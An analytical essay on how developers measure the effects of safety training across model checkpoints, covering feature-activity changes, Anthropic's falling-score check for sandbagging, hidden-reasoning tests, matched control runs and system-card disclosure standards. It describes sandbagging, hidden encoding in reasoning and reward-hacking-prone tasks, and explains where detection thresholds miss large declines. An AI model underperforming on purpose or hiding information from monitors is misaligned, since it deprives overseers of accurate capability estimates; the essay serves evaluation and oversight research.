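Anthropic repeated the analysis for Opus 4.6 and found nothing it considered particularly concerning. It says only that it compared "several checkpoints of post-training", so a reader can't match the changes to training steps. These are the ones it reports:

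| Feature subject | Texts | Change in activity |
|---|---|---|
| AIs in science fiction, and AIs explaining their nature | Agentic misalignment tests | Fell |
| Uncertainty, misinformation and accuracy | Honesty training and tests | Rose |
| Scepticism about supernatural claims | Sycophancy tests | Rose |
| Spiritual and metaphysical content | Many kinds of evaluation | Rose |

The second and third rows fit what the training was meant to do. The first may mean the model had come to treat the scenarios less like fiction, which is Anthropic's tentative reading. The last has no obvious connection to the training's purpose.

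Researchers chose these examples by hand from the features that changed most, so the list favours large changes that are easy to explain. A small change in a feature that controls refusals could matter more and still be left out.

### Scores that fell during training

A developer can also search a series of snapshots for abilities that seem to disappear. Anthropic did this for Opus 4.6 to check for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. If a model began sandbagging partway through training, its score on some dangerous-capability test might drop, even if no plan to fail appeared in its reasoning.

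Anthropic looked at about 200 tasks on which at least two snapshots had made five or more attempts each. It flagged a task if an earlier snapshot's 30th-percentile score was higher than any later snapshot's 70th-percentile score, using 30 resampled trials. Eight tasks met that standard:

| Tasks | Field | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI research | Scores near the maximum, and tasks prone to reward hacking; even the worst snapshot did well |
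| 3 | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Later snapshots often refused |
| 1 | Cybersecurity | A quirk in shorter contexts, which didn't affect success in a longer one |
| 2 | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Not clearly understood |

The helpful-only snapshot didn't refuse the three tasks in the second row and scored highly on them. Comparison with an earlier snapshot revealed the falls in score, and the helpful-only snapshot's results showed that the model probably still had the ability to do the tasks.

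The last two tasks are the worrying ones because their scores fell even though refusals were rare. Anthropic thinks harmless variation in behaviour is responsible, based on what it calls a cursory investigation. That may well be right, but the evidence is thin.

Anthropic admits that this check could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never puts into words. It thinks current models are unlikely to do this, at least consistently, but warns that it may become a larger concern as models become more capable.

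The flagging rule may miss large drops. Suppose a task is marked pass or fail and the percentiles refer to individual attempts. A snapshot that passes 90% of the time has a 30th-percentile score of "pass". If a later snapshot passes 40% of the time, its 70th-percentile score is also "pass", so the rule wouldn't flag the 50-point drop in pass rate. It would flag the task only if the later pass rate fell below about 30%.

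Looking for a drop in score would also miss sandbagging that never lowers the score. If a model started sandbagging while its real ability was growing, its score could stay flat or rise more slowly. The same could happen if the model had underperformed since the first checkpoint.

### An early version that was stronger than Mythos 5.2

Claude Mythos 5.2 raises the reverse problem, since Anthropic reportedly limited some of its abilities on purpose. Help Net Security reports that, during training, Anthropic limited the model's gains in research skills that could speed up AI development, such as optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips and improving language model design. Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, also reports a deliberate limit on some research abilities.

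Mowshowitz describes a possible "before" model, an early version of a model code-named Model 3. He writes that METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested this version and that it was stronger at AI research than the released one. He describes Mythos 5.2 as a variant of Model 3. These are second-hand accounts of what Anthropic and METR did, and they don't give enough detail to tell whether the two versions differ only in the training being studied.

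The difference between the two versions' results measures the effect of the limitation only if the early version was the checkpoint just before Anthropic applied the limit and nothing else changed afterwards. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the end of Model 3's training run in August–September. Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, which leaves time for other training in between. "Variant" could also mean a separate branch rather than an earlier checkpoint.

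The word "limited" is ambiguous too. If Anthropic only left out tasks that would have taught these skills, the final model should have improved less than it otherwise would, but not necessarily become worse than an earlier version. A stronger early version suggests that Anthropic trained some ability away, that the release came from a different branch, or that other training had side effects, and the size of the drop doesn't show which.

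Anthropic itself compares Mythos 5.2 with an earlier release, rating it roughly on par with Opus 5.5 in the limited areas, according to Help Net Security. In September, Anthropic had rated Opus 5.5's overall AI research ability at or slightly above that of Mythos 5.1. If that rating also holds in the limited areas, Mythos 5.2 gained little there over Mythos 5.1. Comparing a model with an earlier release is a reasonable way to tell the public that a risk hasn't grown, but it doesn't show how capable the model would have been without the limit.

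Anthropic's claim that related abilities such as agentic coding were unaffected has the same gap. Mynavi News gives results for FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether the maintainers of open-source projects would accept an AI's changes. Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, scored 49.1%, compared with 45.5% for Opus 5.5 and 32.4% for Fable 5.1. Coding clearly improved between releases, but if the model would have scored, say, 55% without the limit, then the limit did affect coding.

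Testing the early version E and the final model F on both kinds of skill would help. The developer could then calculate

(F − E on limited skills) − (F − E on other skills)

Suppose, with invented scores on comparable scales, that chip-code optimisation falls from 70 to 55 while agentic coding rises from 60 to 64. Subtracting the coding change from the chip-code change gives −15 − 4 = −19. If the other training would have raised both skills equally, the limit lowered the chip-code score by 19 points, more than the 15 that simple subtraction gives. That assumption is far from certain, and the method also assumes that the limit did not affect agentic coding, which is one of the claims in question. A copy of the model trained without the limit would test both assumptions directly.

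Testing a stronger early version is not a serious problem when the goal is to judge danger, because overestimating danger is the safer error. It becomes a problem when someone compares the two versions to measure the limitation's effect.

### When safety data is present from the start

Many safety interventions are spread across training, so they have no single "before" checkpoint. The Olmo 3 team mixed safety examples into several stages of post-training, and OpenAI credits some of GPT-6 Astra's improvement to changes in pretraining data. Comparing the final model with a checkpoint from partway through such training measures only the part of the intervention that came after that checkpoint, along with everything else the model learned in that time.

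A model can also learn safety habits before any step labelled as safety training. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6's initial behaviour by supervised learning on reasoning transcripts from earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5. Those models had already been through safety training. Opus 4.6 may have learned some of their caution from the transcripts, so even a checkpoint saved before its first dedicated safety step might already show the effects of safety training. F − P would then understate how much of the final model's behaviour came from safety training overall, though it could still correctly measure the effect of the last step.

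Training after the intervention causes a similar problem. If A is the checkpoint saved immediately after a safety intervention, then

F − P = (A − P) + (F − A)

A − P is the immediate effect of the intervention, and F − A is the change from later training. If an intervention cuts a harmful behaviour by 10 points and later coding practice brings back 7, a report that gives only F − P will make the intervention look weak. A more accurate summary is that the intervention worked but most of the benefit didn't last.

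### Small steps that add up

Comparing every checkpoint with the one immediately before it can hide a long decline. The total change over k steps is the sum of the individual ones:

P_k − P₀ = (P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁) + … + (P_k − P_{k−1})

Suppose each of ten training steps lowers an honesty score by 1 point, and any comparison between two checkpoints has a standard error of 1 point. Each drop would look like noise when a checkpoint is compared with the one before it, but comparing the final checkpoint with the starting one would show a fall of 10 points, ten times the standard error.

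A moving baseline also makes losses easy to forget. Once a developer accepts a slightly worse checkpoint, it becomes the "before" for the next intervention, and the loss drops out of later reports. Developers can avoid this by keeping one early checkpoint as a fixed reference and testing it alongside the immediate predecessor. Anthropic's falling-score check has the same advantage because it compared earlier snapshots with any later one, but its threshold is set to detect only very large declines.

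More comparisons also mean more false alarms. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one will wrongly show a change is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A developer who finds one surprising drop among many snapshots should repeat that test with fresh attempts before trying to explain it.

### Scores also change without a safety intervention

Checkpoints of the same model can differ widely in capability, as two versions of Claude Mythos Preview did. Epoch AI combined several cybersecurity results and found the April version much stronger than an early internal checkpoint. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that in UK AI Security Institute tests, the earlier version completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and the later version did so in 6 of 10. The later version also completed an attack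 on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier one had never done.

The network result is weak evidence by itself, because a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 37% of the time if the two versions were equally able. A real improvement is much more likely given Epoch AI's broader measure.

Neither account attributes the gain to a particular kind of training. If Anthropic had also carried out a safety intervention between those versions, a simple before-and-after comparison might have made the intervention appear to improve the model's hacking. Ordinary training could also raise a score enough to hide a drop caused by safety training.

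### A control with the safety data left out

The remedy is to give the preceding checkpoint the same amount of further training without the safety data. The developer makes two copies of P. One goes through the planned training and becomes F. The other, C, trains for the same number of steps with the same settings, but ordinary examples replace the safety ones. Then

F − P = (F − C) + (C − P)

C − P is the change that continued training would have produced without the safety data, and F − C is the effect of using the safety data instead of its replacement. Suppose P scores 62 on a test of harmless coding tasks, C scores 66 and F scores 60. The before-and-after comparison shows a loss of 2 points, but the safety data lowered the score by 6, because the model would have gained 4 with the replacement data.

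Anthropic ran an experiment with this structure for a different purpose, to test whether Opus 4.6 was hiding information in its written reasoning, for example in the choice between bullets and numbers. It trained two copies of the Opus 4.6 base model on 11,000 maths transcripts, one with the original reasoning and the other with a paraphrase that should have destroyed any hidden code. Both models did about equally well on a maths competition, so the original wording didn't seem to carry anything important. Comparing either one with the base model wouldn't have answered this question, because the base model hadn't been trained on the transcripts at all.

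If the safety examples are short conversations and the replacement examples are long coding problems, C gets extra coding practice and F − C will exaggerate how much safety training hurts coding performance. Harmless conversations of similar length and format to the safety examples are a fairer substitute. In preference training, the developer can keep the same prompts and choose the preferred answers at random, as the OLMo introspection study did, which preserves the format but removes what the preferences would have taught.

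A matched comparison is harder to make for reinforcement learning, because the model learns from answers it writes itself. The developer can train the comparison copy with the same prompts and number of updates, removing only the safety part of the reward. The two copies will soon write different answers and so learn from different text. That difference is part of the effect being measured, because the change in reward caused it.

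When safety data is included throughout training, the control model has to branch off before any of it appears. For a large model, that could mean repeating most of the training. A developer could instead run the full comparison on a smaller model and, for the large one, train a control that omits the safety data only from the last stage. The small model's result may not hold at full scale, but it's better evidence than a comparison with a "before" checkpoint that has already been trained on much of the safety data.

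### Repeated runs and matched questions

One run of each kind isn't enough, because the order of the examples and the random choices in reinforcement learning can change a score even when the data is the same. The developer should train several pairs of F and C, using the same seed (the starting number for those random choices) for both members of a pair, and calculate the difference within each pair.

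Suppose that five pairs give differences of −8, −6, −7, −5 and −4 points. The average is −6 and the standard deviation is 1.6, so the standard error is 1.6/√5, or 0.7, and the 95% interval runs from about −8 to −4. Someone who had trained only one pair could have reported a drop of 4 points or 8, and a larger test set wouldn't have revealed this variation between pairs.

Both models should also answer the same test questions. If each model answers about 70% of its own separate set of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points. In the earlier example, where both models got the same 1,000 questions and disagreed on only 100 of them, it was about 1 point. Matching that precision with separate sets would take about four times as many questions per model. To account for chance variation in both the training pairs and the questions, the developer can repeatedly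 resample both and recalculate the difference each time.

Few developers will pay for five extra runs of their largest model. Even one control run would be clearly better than none, provided the developer says that it was only one and doesn't draw strong conclusions from a 2-point difference.

The control could also serve as a helpful-only model, since it is trained to follow instructions without the safety data. Unlike most helpful-only models, it would differ from the final model in one known way. It might still refuse some requests, as OpenAI's helpful-only o3-mini did, so a developer estimating a capability ceiling might also need anti-refusal training. The developer should apply that training to a separate copy so that the control stays matched to the final model.

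## What must a system card disclose for the comparison to be checked?

To check a before-and-after comparison, a reader needs to know which two versions the developer tested and how the developer produced one from the other. Existing standards require developers to identify the versions and describe their safeguards, but they contain little about which model each version was trained from and almost nothing about interpretability tools.

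### STREAM

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a higher one for full credit.

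Under the criterion on model versions, a developer must state "whether any instances were identical to the version ultimately deployed". It must also state whether each version it tested had all the safeguards of the released product or a reduced set. If it tested only earlier or alternative versions, it must also estimate how their capabilities differ from the released model's to get full credit. There is no established way to make that estimate, so McCaslin and colleagues accept anything from scores on a shared benchmark to a short description.

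The sample answer for this criterion, about an imaginary system called Apex 2.7, lists a pre-mitigation version from 1 November 2024 and a post-mitigation version from 15 December that is identical to the released one. A reader would know exactly which versions produced the scores, but not what training took place in the six weeks between them.

Other STREAM criteria help a reader separate a model's ability from its willingness. The developer must state which safeguards were active in each test and whether the developer tried to get round them. It should also disclose how far refusals affected the result, such as by counting refused items. It must list its prompting methods, tools and any fine-tuning, and give a margin of error. It must also either report results under different conditions, such as different levels of safeguards, or state that it didn't test any.

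McCaslin and colleagues note that in two chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's o1 system card, the post-mitigation model scored higher than the pre-mitigation one. They suggest that fine-tuning a model to be helpful-only may lower its performance. A reader can't confirm that without knowing how OpenAI made the pre-mitigation model, and STREAM doesn't fully require developers to explain how they made such models.

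STREAM covers only capability tests. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Extending it to interpretability would take new criteria, because a probe's accuracy depends on choices that a benchmark doesn't involve, such as which checkpoint the researchers fitted the probe on.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has a broader scope. The Code covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) and is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. This part is for developers of the most advanced models. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafting chairs assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

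A developer that signs the Code must send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time it releases a model. The report must describe how scores compare "across the model versions, and across the evaluation settings". It must also compare the model's risk with safeguards to its risk when fully elicited. This is close to comparing a final model with a helpful-only one, although a developer could elicit the model in other ways.

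The developer must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples will usually reveal frequent refusals. If a model refuses 75% of items, the chance that none of the five shows a refusal is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If it refuses 10%, that chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the samples can't replace a count of refusals.

The Code's only requirement on training is a "high-level description" of how the developer built the model and how this differs from its other products. A developer could meet this requirement without identifying the checkpoint from before a safety intervention.

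The Code covers what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, so it includes tests for deception. Interpretability is less clearly covered. The Code's examples of evaluation methods don't include it, but evaluation teams should have access to activations and gradients where appropriate. (Gradients show how a small change in the model would affect its output.) A developer that relied on an interpretability result to argue that a risk was acceptable would probably have to report it, but no provision specifically requires the developer to disclose whether it froze or refitted the tool.

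The public may see much less than the AI Office does. The Office receives the full report, except for any redactions that national security law requires. The public version is a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results, and the developer can remove commercial secrets from it. The full report could therefore include a complete comparison across versions that doesn't appear in any system card. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information and access to models were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

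The Code also gives the previous release a formal role. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The benchmarks must meet the Code's rules on model evaluations, which require good elicitation. That requirement should stop a developer from qualifying just by making the new model refuse more often.

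### Developers' own commitments

Developers' own promises are vaguer. McCaslin and colleagues quote two from 2025. OpenAI promised to publish the "scope of testing performed", capability results for each category of risk it tracks, and its reasons for deploying the model. Anthropic promised to release "key information related to the evaluation and deployment of our models".

Neither sentence specifies which version the developer must test or requires the developer to trace how that version was derived from earlier ones. OpenAI's wording mentions capability results, and Anthropic's could include interpretability if the company considers it key information. A card that identifies the snapshot behind a result, as the Opus 5 card sometimes does, gives more detail than these commitments clearly require.

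### What outside evaluators can obtain

An outsider with access to the models can run a comparison instead of relying on the card. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access, AL1 to AL3. The right-hand column of this table lists the comparisons that evaluators could make with each:

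| Access | What evaluators can use | Comparisons they can make |
|---|---|---|
| Public product only | The final model with its safeguards | The final model with earlier products |
| AL1 | The final model, checkpoints and helpful-only versions, through queries; their written reasoning; safety classifiers switched on or off | Answers and scores from any two of these versions; the effect of the classifiers |
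| AL2 | Everything in AL1, plus fine-tuning and the probabilities of output words | A supplied helpful-only model with one the evaluators make themselves; shifts in probability that don't change the answer |
| AL3 | Everything in AL2, plus activations, gradients and detailed information about training data | Frozen and refitted probes, autoencoders and crosscoders on different versions |

Fine-tuning is the most useful addition at AL2, because evaluators could make their own helpful-only model to check the developer's.

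Interpretability comparisons need AL3 access, because AL2 doesn't include activations. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted AL3 access on closed models. They think developers can already provide AL2.

They also argue that the Code requires at least AL1, including access to checkpoints. The argument is strong for helpful-only versions, because after release the Code requires developers to give some independent evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as the helpful-only model version, if it exists". It is weaker for checkpoints, which the provisions on outside access don't name. An evaluator might therefore receive the final and helpful-only models but not the preceding checkpoint, and be unable to isolate the effect of safety training.

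Evaluators with access to the versions also need to know how they are related. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of information that developers could share, covering training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures. The list doesn't include a record of which checkpoint each version came from. Without one, evaluators could measure every version accurately and still not know what the differences meant.

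Time also limits outside evaluations. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week or less. With more time, evaluators can repeat tests and fix faults, but Charnock and colleagues warn that the model may change so much meanwhile that the tested version no longer represents the released one. Evaluators could address this by repeating a small part of the test on the final model.

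### Checking the developer's account

Even evaluators with full access to a checkpoint have to trust the developer's label on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that would reduce this dependence. Auditors would see non-public information, such as training processes and model internals, and could interview staff. They could then use training records to check the developer's claim about which earlier checkpoints a model was trained from.

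Brundage and colleagues define four AI assurance levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which describe how confident people can be in an audit's conclusions. AAL-1 matches the best current practice. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors get more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. Only AAL-4 would rule out significant deception by the company, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

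When a developer saves a checkpoint, it could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that doesn't reveal the weights. An auditor could later recalculate the hash on the developer's servers to check that the file is the same. This would catch a substituted checkpoint, but it wouldn't show how the developer had trained it.

### The danger of sharing a helpful-only model

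Giving outsiders a helpful-only model is risky. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use one to help with a cyberattack. They recommend supervised access, in which evaluators either work on the developer's premises or send queries through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Temporary accounts and activity logs would add protection. The Code also allows stricter selection and security for evaluators who use a helpful-only model.

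Supervised access makes it much harder to steal the weights, but it doesn't stop an evaluator from misusing the model's answers. The developer might need to read the evaluators' queries to detect misuse, but the Code bars it from storing or analysing test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission. The two sides could agree on monitoring in advance, or have a third party keep the logs.

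Storing the model is also a risk, but if the developer deletes it after the evaluation, nobody can repeat the comparison. Keeping it under tight security is better if other researchers are likely to question the result.

### A minimal disclosure list

The items in the table below come from STREAM, the Code and the problems that arise when a reader doesn't know how two versions of a model are related. No existing standard contains all of them. The third column applies them to Anthropic's influence-campaign test in the Opus 5 card, where the helpful-only model earned most of the available points and the fully trained model refused.

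| Item to disclose | Closest existing requirement | Opus 5 influence-campaign test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of both versions | STREAM and the Code | A helpful-only version and the fully trained model, described by type | Partial |
| Ancestry of both versions | None | No shared checkpoint or branching point | **Blank** |
| How the developer made the helpful-only model | STREAM, in part | "Reduced harmlessness training", with no method or amount | Partial |
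| Training that separates the two versions | The Code, at a high level | No list of steps | **Blank** |
| Safeguards active in each test | STREAM and the Code | None on the helpful-only version; the card's default for the final model is to include them | Given |
| Prompts, elicitation effort and refusals | STREAM and the Code | Tools, platform limits and difficulty levels, but no count of the helpful-only model's refusals | Partial |
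| Interpretability tool frozen or refitted | None | No tool involved | Does not apply |
| Number of snapshots tried | None | No number for this test | **Blank** |
| Uncertainty | STREAM and the Code | Median of eight runs, with no margin of error | Partial |

The missing details don't undermine that main finding, but they matter to a reader who wants to know how much of the gap came from safety training, or whether Opus 5's small leads over Opus 4.8 are real.

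Anthropic could fill in the uncertainty without running the test again, by publishing the eight scores behind each median. For eight independent runs, the range from the second-lowest score to the second-highest contains the true median at least

1 − 2 × (1 + 8)/2⁸ = 93%

of the time. Readers could then see whether the ranges for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 overlapped.

The elicitation item matters most when a developer gives the two versions different numbers of attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which covers eight developers, records one use of "pass@5", where a model passes a task if any of five attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task 20% of the time, its chance of passing with five independent attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the developer gave the helpful-only model five attempts and the final model one, the card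 would show a gap of 47 percentage points between two equally able models.

### Disclosing ancestry without trade secrets

Developers may object that these details would help competitors. That is a reasonable concern for the contents of a training dataset, but ancestry can take only a few sentences. Here is an invented example:

> Both versions come from the checkpoint saved just before refusal training. The helpful-only model then received 2,000 steps of anti-refusal training. The final model received 10,000 steps, about a fifth of them on safety data and the rest on coding. We tested three helpful-only snapshots and report results from the last one.

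A reader would learn that the final model had far more coding practice, so safety training alone couldn't explain the difference between the two scores. The disclosure would reveal very little to competitors about how to build the model. If the exact step counts were sensitive, the developer could round them or give only the order and purpose of each stage.

When details must stay private, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent third party and publishing its statement in the card. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing sensitive material to a few auditors on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, and using AI to summarise information too sensitive to share directly.

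The value of such a statement depends on what it covers. Charnock and colleagues mention one in which OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. A yes-or-no assurance offers some comfort, but readers can't use it to work out the size or cause of an effect. A useful statement about ancestry would confirm that both versions came from the named checkpoint and that the list of later training steps was complete. The card should also mark withheld items as withheld, so readers don't mistake them for oversights.

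### The cost of extra testing

Most of the table requires no new tests, because the developer already knows which versions it used, where they came from, which safeguards were on and how many snapshots it tried. Only the margin of error may need repeated runs, which take computing power and staff time and may delay the release. A matched control trained without the safety data would be a separate and much larger undertaking.

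If the developer hasn't tested one of the versions, testing it on a random sample of the questions may be enough. Suppose two models disagree on about 10% of questions, as in the earlier example with 1,000 questions. On a random sample of 100, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, giving a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way. That would easily confirm a 43-point fall caused by refusals, but it couldn't detect a 2-point loss of ability. The developer should choose the sample before seeing any results, so that it can't pick favourable questions.

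Supervising outside evaluators also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms, which would shorten negotiations, and having one staff member coordinate the work.

Developers can also publish some results after the release. The AI Office can let a developer send its full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the developer is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version. A system card could similarly give the model's ancestry at launch and add a fuller comparison later. The delay would be acceptable for measuring what a safety intervention changed, but not for estimating a dangerous capability, because the developer needs that estimate to decide whether to release the model.
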